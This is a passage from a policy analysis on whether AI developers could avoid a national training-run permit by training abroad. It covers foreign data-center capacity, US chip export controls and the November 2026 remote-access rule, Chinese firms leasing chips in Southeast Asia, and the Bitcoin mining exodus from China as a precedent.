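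The wait for a grid connection is often the longest part of a project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank Germany last because its projects take the longest. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists grid connections as a limit on data center growth, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. According to Asianet Newsable's account of the report, planned projects in Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support. The Nordic countries may therefore have less room for new sites than their plentiful electricity suggests.

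A country with spare power still has to get chips, and a new foreign site has to compete for them with the large American companies. The chip supply chain is under increasing strain, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

Existing tenants are the other obstacle. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI companies probably still had less than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, but their share could become much larger within a few years. If it does, a smaller developer looking for 32,500 chips abroad will have fewer owners to approach, while the top companies will already have chips of their own in several countries.

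### Would displaced runs pay for new capacity?

Epoch AI's cost estimates for Nusajaya and for CoreWeave's Norwegian site both come to about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings. At that price, a site just large enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $1 billion. Renting out the chips for that run at $2.95 per chip-hour would bring in about $207 million, a fifth of the site's cost. The owner would need about five consecutive runs, or 15 months, to recover the investment. Electricity and staff costs would make it take longer.

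If a permit requirement sent ten runs of this size abroad every year, they would occupy two or three such sites, which together would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $2.5 billion to build. That demand could justify some new construction. But it is about a seventh of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to Nusajaya alone, so the existing expansion could absorb it if the owners had room.

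Foreign capacity is growing mainly because customers want to use AI and governments want an AI industry. A permit requirement would add a little to that demand, but the sites would be built anyway. This makes it harder for the country requiring permits to keep training from moving abroad. Even if the displaced runs were too few to support a foreign site, their developers could get capacity by outbidding some of the other customers there.

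### Local opposition in the United States

Opposition to data centers could push more construction abroad than a permit would. In a March 2026 Gallup survey cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that New York's governor issued an executive order on very large data centers in July and that a lawsuit is challenging a 500-megawatt project in the state.

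So far there is little sign that this has moved much construction to other countries. The American share of new capacity was higher in the first half of 2026 than its average since 2022, and Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reported in November that many very large projects were still going ahead. But the capacity figures may lag, because chips that arrived in early 2026 went into buildings that companies had planned well before.

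The effect could become large if opposition causes long delays. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay drops the United States from first to fifth in the ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Companies would then have a good reason to build in those countries even without a permit requirement. Once they owned working clusters there, even a fairly short review at home might lead them to move a training run abroad.

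## How chip export controls narrow or leave open the foreign route

US export law covers nearly all the advanced chips that a new cluster abroad would need, including chips made in Taiwan for a Malaysian buyer. The US government could restrict training abroad by controlling who gets chips and on what conditions. It now uses this power mainly against Chinese companies. An American developer who wanted to avoid a training permit would meet few obstacles in the export rules, which in some countries favor American companies over local ones.

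### From an order to an export license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur orders 4,000 H100s. The seller first classifies the chip under US rules by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips rated at 4,800 or more generally fall into the most tightly controlled class.

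The seller then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, any of which can trigger a license requirement. For example, a Norwegian company can buy H100s for a site in Norway without a license, but the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs one. The seller is responsible for what it has good reason to suspect as well as what it knows.

If the order needs a license, the seller applies to BIS and gives the chips' total TPP, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The total for 4,000 H100s is about 63 million. BIS reviews the application with other departments, including Defense and State, and can refuse it, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips.

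After delivery, the buyer may need another license to send the chips to another country (a "reexport") or to give them a new user or a new use within Malaysia (an "in-country transfer"). A change of customer at a data center can therefore require a new license years after the chips arrived.

### How US law covers a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it, and a server containing it may be shipped to Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to such goods. It applies if a foreign-made chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC relies on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so its advanced chips meet this test whether the customer is Nvidia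 or a European chip designer.

The chip must also be of a type the rule lists and be going to a destination the rule covers, which for advanced AI chips now means anywhere in the world. BIS kept this worldwide coverage in November 2026 when it canceled most of the regulation that had introduced it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the decision to keep it a major development.

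Coverage gives BIS authority over a shipment, but the seller still has to work out whether it needs a license. Most shipments to close allies do not. BIS could require licenses for them by amending its own regulations, without the consent of Taiwan or the buyer's government.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came closer than any other US regulation to a general limit on computing abroad. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom could import chips fairly freely. China and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. The remaining countries received allocations measured in total processing performance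 (TPP), a system that Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes as "a global rationing regime".

The standard allocation for a middle-tier country was about 790 million TPP through 2027, or 50,000 H100s, which would have supported one 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at a time. Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer each year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025).

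American cloud companies could instead apply for "universal validated end user" status, which let them ship chips to their own foreign data centers without a license for each order. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. They could place no more than 25 percent outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Chips shipped under this status did not count against the host country's allocation.

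These limits would have done little to stop a large company from avoiding a permit. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in one middle-tier country, enough for two 10^26 FLOP runs at once. It could have put several times as many in Norway. A smaller developer renting from a local cloud company in a middle-tier country would have had much more trouble, because the cloud company's chips would have come out of the national allocation.

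The Diffusion Rule also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No other part of US export law had a compute threshold like that of a training permit. This control restricted where the weights could go and who could have them, but it set no conditions for starting a run. An American company could still have trained in an allied country and kept the weights there.

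BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. By then, according to Morrison Foerster, industry and allied governments had protested it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which older requirements still applied.

### H200 sales to China and the May 2026 guidance

The next change made it easier for Chinese developers to train at home. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licenses to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, but not the newer B200.

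The licenses require the buyer to screen its data center's customers and prevent unauthorized remote use. An independent laboratory must check every shipment. The applicant must list any remote users who are located in, or have a parent company based in, China, Russia or six other places. BIS can thus make a chip license depend on who will log in to the computers, and a government would need that power to enforce a training permit abroad.

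Starting in November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required sellers to get a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the chips were going somewhere else. The Diffusion Rule moved this headquarters test to a different section of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the test had lapsed. On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. BIS also let legitimate data center operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

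This left a gap, because a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy H100s but not to rent them from a Malaysian owner. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The rule of November 19, 2026

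BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes that gap, which Chinese developers had used to lease computers in Southeast Asia. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release (2026).

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier now needs a license to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that gives significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company's base is determined by where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through a reseller. BIS decides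 applications case by case. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

The rule applies to data centers "wherever located" and depends on the customer's country, not the data center's. Stan (2026) reports this correctly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes restrictions on data centers in countries under arms embargoes. That would leave out Malaysia, where much of the leasing took place.

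Section 744.24 also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, the owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that were doing so when the rule was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments are open to dispute.

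A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on illegally. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft can therefore bring H100s into Malaysia without a license if its supplier files the reports, but a Malaysian cloud company needs one.

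The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the limits on how much computing power American companies could place abroad and the control on model weights. No US export control specific to model weights remains, so a developer that trains abroad doesn't need a license of that kind to bring the finished model home or send it to most other countries.

### Why 12 million TPP is a low threshold

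Access becomes "significant" above 12 million TPP in total. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of the faster B200s. Running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over 2 percent of a 10^26 FLOP run. They would need more than ten years to finish the whole run.

| Amount of computing | TPP | H100s |
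|---|---|---|
| Threshold in section 744.24 | 12 million | 760 |
| Diffusion Rule exemption for small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| 10^26 FLOP in one year | 127 million | 8,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 514 million | 32,500 |
| Diffusion Rule allocation for a middle-tier country | 790 million | 50,000 |

The low threshold makes it hard for a customer to stay under it by renting a small cluster for a long time. TPP measures speed, whereas a training permit would depend on total FLOP. To catch every 10^26 FLOP run lasting up to a year, a regulator has to set its hardware threshold at about 127 million TPP, a quarter of what a 90-day run needs. The threshold in section 744.24 is a tenth of that one-year figure.

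A customer also can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between connected sites. The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each provide 400 H100s to a Chinese customer would together exceed the limit. A permit law could use a similar definition to cover developers who split a run among several sites, although it would be harder to apply to sites that exchange data only occasionally, as in some reinforcement learning.

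### What an American developer can still do abroad

None of this applies to an American company that rents computers in another country for its own training run. Whether Section 744.24 applies depends on where the customer's parent company is based, and the United States is not on the list. The size of the run and the safety of the model make no difference.

| Host country | American company buys chips for its own site | American company rents chips already installed |
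|---|---|---|
| Norway or Australia | No license | No license |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No license if the supplier files reports | No license |
| United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia | License | No new license, unless conditions on the original one restrict customers |

The Gulf countries are the main exception. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restores older license requirements for a group of countries that includes them. Waiting for a license adds to the cost of moving a run there, and in the earlier example a six-month wait would cost more than the $160 million move itself. The government could also use a Gulf license to impose conditions on training, which it can't do in Norway because an American company needs no license there.

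A developer that moves its headquarters abroad would lose some of these advantages. If it moved to Singapore, its suppliers would need licenses to supply it with new chips in any of the five countries, including Singapore, but still not in Norway or Australia. A startup founded in Paris is in the same position, so these controls hardly affect newcomers that start in friendly countries.

The November rule may even free up foreign computers for American developers. SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI (2026). At $2.95 per chip-hour, that would rent about 120,000 H100s for four years. Some of these deals were probably for chips that suppliers had not yet delivered. But owners who lose Chinese customers for chips they already have will want new customers, and an American company can take over such a lease without a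 license.

Export policy makes foreign projects riskier, even where no license is needed today. BIS announced, abandoned and replaced its worldwide system within two years, so a developer who signs a lease for four or five years has to consider that the rules may change again before the lease ends.

### Attaching a training permit to a chip license

The government could use the same system to enforce a training permit. In place of asking whether a data center's customer is Chinese, the rule would ask whether the customer has approval for its run. It could work like this:

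1. BIS requires a license for any foreign cluster above a set size, such as 127 million TPP, in every country and whoever owns it.
2. As a condition of the license, the operator agrees not to host a run above 10^26 FLOP unless the developer has a permit from the US regulator or from a foreign regulator with equivalent standards.
3. The operator records which customer used how many chips and for how long, and reports large users to BIS.
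4. If the operator breaks the agreement, BIS can refuse it further chips, spare parts and servicing.

The operator could do most of this without inspecting a customer's code or data. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed needs about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 FLOP, or about 14 million with 8-bit arithmetic. A customer who has used fewer chip-hours than that at a site can't have reached the threshold there. The operator would ask a customer above that level for a permit or evidence that they were doing something else, such as answering users' requests. A developer who divided a run between unrelated operators would escape this check unless BIS combined the operators' reports.

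Most of these steps have precedents. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a license for each order. Operators might have to give details of their customers and security, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), and the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure". According to JD Supra, the Diffusion Rule required some buyers in allied countries to certify that they would not transfer computing power outside those countries, even by renting it out over the internet. The January 2026 licenses for China require screening of remote users, and section 744.24 covers changes of customer after delivery.

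The host-government version would affect newcomers differently. If Norway promised to require permits for all large runs on its territory, a Norwegian startup would need approval just as an American company would. BIS could license exports to such countries faster or drop the license requirement, while sites elsewhere would have to accept conditions individually. Host countries would then have a reason to adopt permits, and several of them could turn such arrangements into a treaty.

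This plan would reverse part of current policy. The November rule excludes American companies from the license requirement in the five countries because BIS considers them less likely to divert chips to China. But American companies are also the most likely to move a training run abroad to avoid a permit, so the government would have to end the exclusion or attach the permit condition to it.

Congress authorized BIS to control exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. A permit meant to prevent the theft of dangerous models or their use in weapons development would fit those purposes fairly well, but one that covers general product safety would be easier to challenge. Congress could avoid the dispute by authorizing the export condition in the permit law itself.

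### Limits of the chip license as a lever

The biggest gap in export controls is the chips already abroad. Owners outside the United States and China have roughly 8 million H100-equivalents, most of which they received without any condition about training permits. If world capacity doubled every year, today's chips would be a quarter of the total in two years, so conditions on new shipments would soon cover most computing power. But the older chips could still perform as many 10^26 FLOP runs as before. The gap would shrink quickly only for the largest runs, which need far more chips than most older sites have.

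BIS could try to cover the installed chips by treating an unapproved training run as a change of use, as section 744.24 does for Chinese customers. The legal basis would be weaker, because an operator who bought chips in 2024 with no restriction on serving American customers could reasonably object to a new one. The threat to withhold future chips would probably matter more than the legal argument.

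A host country could also use chips that fall outside American control. This is difficult because the foreign direct product rule covers nearly every advanced chip from TSMC. Since January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has also required manufacturers and packagers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Chips made in China are the main alternative. Runs of 10^26 FLOP are already possible on Chinese hardware, for example at Huawei's Horinger site. A Western developer that trained there would face serious security concerns and political trouble at home, although a foreign startup might accept them.

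BIS also struggles to enforce its existing rules. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, roughly the power a million H100s would use. Enforcing permits would be easier in one respect, since a large cluster stays in one place and its operator usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia. But BIS would have to judge how customers use their chips, not just where the chips are. A false report about a training run would be harder to detect than a missing server, and inspectors would need the host government's cooperation to enter the site.

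Allied governments would probably resist. The Diffusion Rule's list of close allies included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so Poland faced limits that Germany did not. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule imposed worldwide licensing and country quotas "regardless of use case or cluster size". A license requirement that started at 127 million TPP would partly address that complaint by exempting ordinary business purchases. It would not satisfy a government that objects to American officials deciding which models its companies may train in its own territory.

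The November rule lists ways the United States could penalize countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. These penalties are easier to justify against a country that lets smugglers supply China than against Norway for hosting a run that Norwegian law allows. Applying the condition only to American developers would meet less resistance, but a developer in Paris or Oslo could then use the same cluster without a permit.

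## Chinese developers who trained in Southeast Asia

Some Chinese companies trained models in Southeast Asia because US export controls kept them from buying the best chips at home. This is the closest real case to training abroad to avoid a permit, and it shows how quickly training can move and how a host country responds. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the Chinese government did not forbid the move.

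### Leases in Singapore and Malaysia

By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. The Chinese companies typically leased data centers owned and operated by non-Chinese companies. Training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.

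One operator in Singapore told the newspaper that the practice was "all legally compliant". US export rules did not yet cover computing power rented over a network, and the administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which was partly meant to close that gap.

The claim that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest models in Southeast Asia rests on two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Neither company responded to questions, and the report does not give the size of any run.

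The evidence about the hardware is better. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation based on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts. The investigation found that Aivres, a Californian server maker, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and these computers ultimately served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. The US government blacklisted Aivres's parent company, China's Inspur, in 2023, but did not blacklist Aivres itself.

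DeepSeek was an exception because it trained in China, where it had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the export bans took effect. It was also working with Huawei on Chinese alternatives. The Decoder cites a later report that DeepSeek was using thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from Southeast Asian data centers.

Under export controls, a company with enough chips at home has no need to train abroad. A permit requirement would restrict what a developer does with chips it already has. An American company in DeepSeek's position would need approval for a large run at home, so it would still have a reason to train abroad even with enough chips.

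### ByteDance's planned cluster

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Each system holds 72 B200 chips, for a total of 36,000. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) values them at about $2.5 billion, or $69,000 per chip.

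A B200 has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster would perform

36,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 36 days, and a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about six months. At 30 percent utilization, the smaller run would take 48 days. The cluster could therefore complete several runs a year above the usual permit threshold, but could not finish the largest known run in 90 days.

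These figures describe a plan. The w.media article describes work still to be done, although its headline presents ByteDance as deploying the chips. The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) attaches the condition "if the plan goes through" to the cost. The details came from unnamed people, but an Aolani spokesperson said the company was already operating about $100 million worth of hardware. At $69,000 per chip, that amount would buy about 1,400 B200s, which would need almost two and a half years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

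The $3 billion of Blackwell computers in the shipping records is better evidence of real capacity. At the same price, that is about 43,000 B200s. But the shipments may have gone to many different sites, and some of the delivered servers may not be running.

### Japan, Indonesia and Thailand

Chinese companies also rented chips in other countries. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s. If those chips are connected, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 86 days.

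INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia for financial and scientific models. Tan considers this orders of magnitude too few to train a new leading model. The shortfall is smaller for a 10^26 FLOP run. If the chips are B200s, they would finish such a run in about 18 months, and finishing in 90 days would require about six times as many.

The evidence on Thailand is weaker. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. OODA Loop reported that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, said Moonshot had trained it in a Thai data center. Three unnamed people confirmed that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips, but the claim about the location comes from Kratsios. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that Moonshot had "accessed" chips in Thailand, which could mean anything from a few experiments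 to the whole run. Moonshot also has an arrangement with Alibaba for 20,000 older Nvidia chips, whose location is unclear, according to The Next Web.

### Malaysia's response

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur that March with hard drives full of training data. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers, according to Asia Times, and planned to take the finished models back to China.

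Malaysia's trade ministry replied that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. The ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers "are free to make their own commercial decisions", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It also warned companies against evading export controls and offered to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive goods. China's foreign ministry said it opposed coercing other countries into restricting cooperation with China.

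The following month, Malaysia began requiring permits for high-performance American chips. According to The Decoder, the permits were meant to stop buyers from shipping the chips on to other countries. The requirement did not affect a Chinese company whose rented chips stayed in Malaysia.

This response made economic sense for Malaysia, because smuggling put its supply of American chips at risk while rentals brought in business. Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes governments across Southeast Asia as seeking data center investment from both American and Chinese companies while the United States pursues smuggling networks. Chinese data center operators and cloud companies were expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

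In 2024, according to The Decoder, the US government made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese companies. G42 would otherwise have lost its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. Malaysia's data centers faced no comparable demand over their Chinese customers in 2025.

### The American response

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Tan explains that the bill would extend the legal definition of an export to include remote access to computing power. BIS could then require cloud companies to check their customers and could punish those that did not comply. The bill would also cover data centers inside the United States, where BIS has few ways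 to stop a Chinese company from renting chips.

The vote did not change the law, and companies kept making deals. When ByteDance's Malaysian plan became public two months later, Nvidia said it had no objection and that the deal complied with export controls, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026).

After Kimi K3 appeared, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that this was unusual for an enforcement office because the practice was legal. The Commerce Department had already shelved a draft rule limiting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

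By early November, Chinese companies expected new restrictions. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that a major Chinese cloud company was discussing whether to reserve more chips abroad and that others had already contacted data centers. The article appeared on November 12, four days before BIS released its rule on remote access. The rule took effect on November 19.

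### How long the route stayed open

The answer depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Time until the rule took effect |
|---|---|
| First US controls on advanced AI chips, October 2022 | 49 months |
| Move to restrict H20 sales, April 2025 | 19 months |
| Financial Times report, November 2025 | Almost 12 months |
| House vote, January 2026 | 10 months |

Companies already renting above the limit get a further 90-day grace period. Even the shortest of these periods is long compared with a training run. Between the House vote and the rule, a cluster like the one ByteDance planned could have finished eight consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

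The US government could have acted sooner because, according to Tan, BIS already had the authority to restrict foreign data centers through conditions on chip licenses. Tan suggests that leaving the gap open may have served a purpose, since it preserved sales for American companies, let the government see what Chinese developers were doing and allowed it to threaten restrictions later. Diplomacy may also have slowed enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

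A government determined to enforce a permit could therefore close such a gap much faster. Once the administration had decided, it could act without the Senate or the host countries, and the rule took effect three days after its release.

If Congress debated a permit law for months, developers could lease chips abroad before it took effect, in a rush like the one in November. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years. If developers signed leases that long, a law that exempted existing leases could let them keep training abroad without a permit into the 2030s.

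Closing the gap in one host country at a time would probably not have worked either. Moonshot has asked about data centers in Europe, mainly for serving users but also for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The November rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so moving from Malaysia to Europe does not avoid it.

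### What stayed in China

Chinese law does not let the large technology companies take private data out of the country. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that companies therefore have to train in China when they customize a model using a Chinese client's data. The rule did not stop companies from training their general models abroad.

Chinese companies were also increasingly using Chinese chips at home to answer users' requests. They could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, then copy it to China and run it on Huawei chips. But they served foreign customers from Southeast Asian data centers too, so some of the capacity they rented there would have been useful even without export controls.

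Beijing's preference for domestic chips in China's data centers also led many companies to look for Nvidia chips abroad, according to Asia Times. Beijing relaxed this policy somewhat in 2026. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200s that summer, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), although Beijing still limited their use in China. Ten thousand H200s would take almost ten months to complete a 10^26 FLOP run. The planned Malaysian cluster would be more than eight times as fast, so it is not surprising that Chinese companies were still looking for capacity abroad in November.

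### How far the comparison holds

| | Chinese companies under US export controls | American developer under a US permit |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at home | They cannot buy the best chips | It needs approval for a large run |
| Source of the obstacle | Mainly a foreign government | Its own government |
| Home government's position on training abroad | Does not forbid it | Could forbid it |
| Main benefit of training abroad | Better chips | A shorter wait, or a way around a refusal |

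Seven months after the H20 restriction, two of China's largest developers were training their newest models abroad. They could move this quickly because they could rent computers that were already installed, and engineers could carry the data on a plane. Neither depends on why a developer leaves, so the speed of the move is also relevant to a permit. An American developer might have to wait longer today, because large clusters are much harder to find.

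The case also shows that a developer can get a cluster abroad without building one or finding one that is already available. Under ByteDance's plan, Aolani would have expanded its hardware to about 25 times its previous value to serve that one customer. An American company with years of work to offer could make a similar deal. A startup that wants to train one model after being refused a permit probably could not, because a supplier would hesitate to buy $2.5 billion of chips for a customer that might leave after a few months.

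Host countries would probably treat an American developer much as Malaysia treated Chinese developers. Malaysia enforced its own laws and left other decisions to the data centers. If training without an American permit were legal in Malaysia, its government would have little reason to stop it unless the United States threatened its supply of chips or offered something in return.

The number of Chinese companies that moved is a poor guide to how many developers would leave because of a permit requirement. ByteDance could not have obtained the chips it wanted by waiting at home, whereas most American applicants could expect approval after a review. The Chinese companies were more like developers whose permit applications have already been refused. The reports also can't be used to estimate the leakage rate, because nobody knows how much training the export controls prevented or how much of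 the rented capacity served foreign users.

Above all, the case does not test whether developers would defy their own government. Alibaba and ByteDance trained abroad in a way that US law was widely understood to allow, and China's foreign ministry defended cooperation with Malaysia. Smugglers broke US law, but that was a foreign country's law. The closest test is China's restriction on private data, and according to the industry insiders, the companies kept the affected training in China. This is weak evidence, since a company that broke the rule would have kept quiet about it. If Beijing had required approval for large runs anywhere in the world, ByteDance would have had much more to lose by ignoring the requirement, because its headquarters and about three-quarters of its revenue are in China.

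## What happened when other industries faced rules in one country only

There is better evidence from other industries than from AI on how much activity moves abroad when one country restricts it. Researchers have measured the effects of China's ban on Bitcoin mining, Europe's carbon price and American pollution rules. Bitcoin mining reappeared abroad within months, while most of the activity subject to the carbon price and the pollution rules stayed.

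### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining physically resembles AI training in that both use electricity to run warehouses full of specialized chips. Mining machines compete to guess a number, and the winner adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and collects newly created bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses per second, usually measured in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, or EH/s. Anyone can estimate the hashrate from how quickly new batches appear, but the public record doesn't show where the machines are.

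The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, estimates where bitcoin miners are located using data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share of mining was already falling before the government's crackdown, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. The crackdown came in May and June 2021. In June, the total hashrate, the computing power used to mine bitcoin worldwide, dropped 38 percent, and declared mining in China fell to practically zero (Rauchs, October 2021, *Geographic shift*).

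The total hash rate recovered quickly from its low of 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021. By December 21 it was 194 EH/s, almost the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s. These figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), which also found that China was again the second-largest mining country.

The table also includes recent estimates from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Philpot works for Luxor, which sells services to miners and uses a different method from Cambridge's.

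| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% | 17% |

If total hashrate was about the same in January 2022 as before the ban, China had lost a little over half of its mining and growth elsewhere had made up the loss. But the machines added abroad did not necessarily come from China. Miners also buy new equipment, and American hashrate had already grown from 16 to 26 EH/s between January and June 2021, so some of the later growth would have happened without a ban.

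Many mining machines left China. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of them crossing the border into Kazakhstan, while other owners shipped theirs to North America. Chinese miners were used to moving equipment, because every year they took it from Xinjiang in the north to Sichuan in the south for cheap hydropower in the rainy season. In 2020 this raised Sichuan's share of Chinese mining from 15 to 61 percent.

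Kazakhstan's cryptocurrency mining boom was short. Power failures and a week-long internet shutdown interrupted mining in the winter of 2021–22, and the government then raised taxes on miners and pursued unregistered ones. By 2026 the country had dropped out of the top ten for mining. A government that welcomes an industry's machines may change its mind once they strain the country's power grid.

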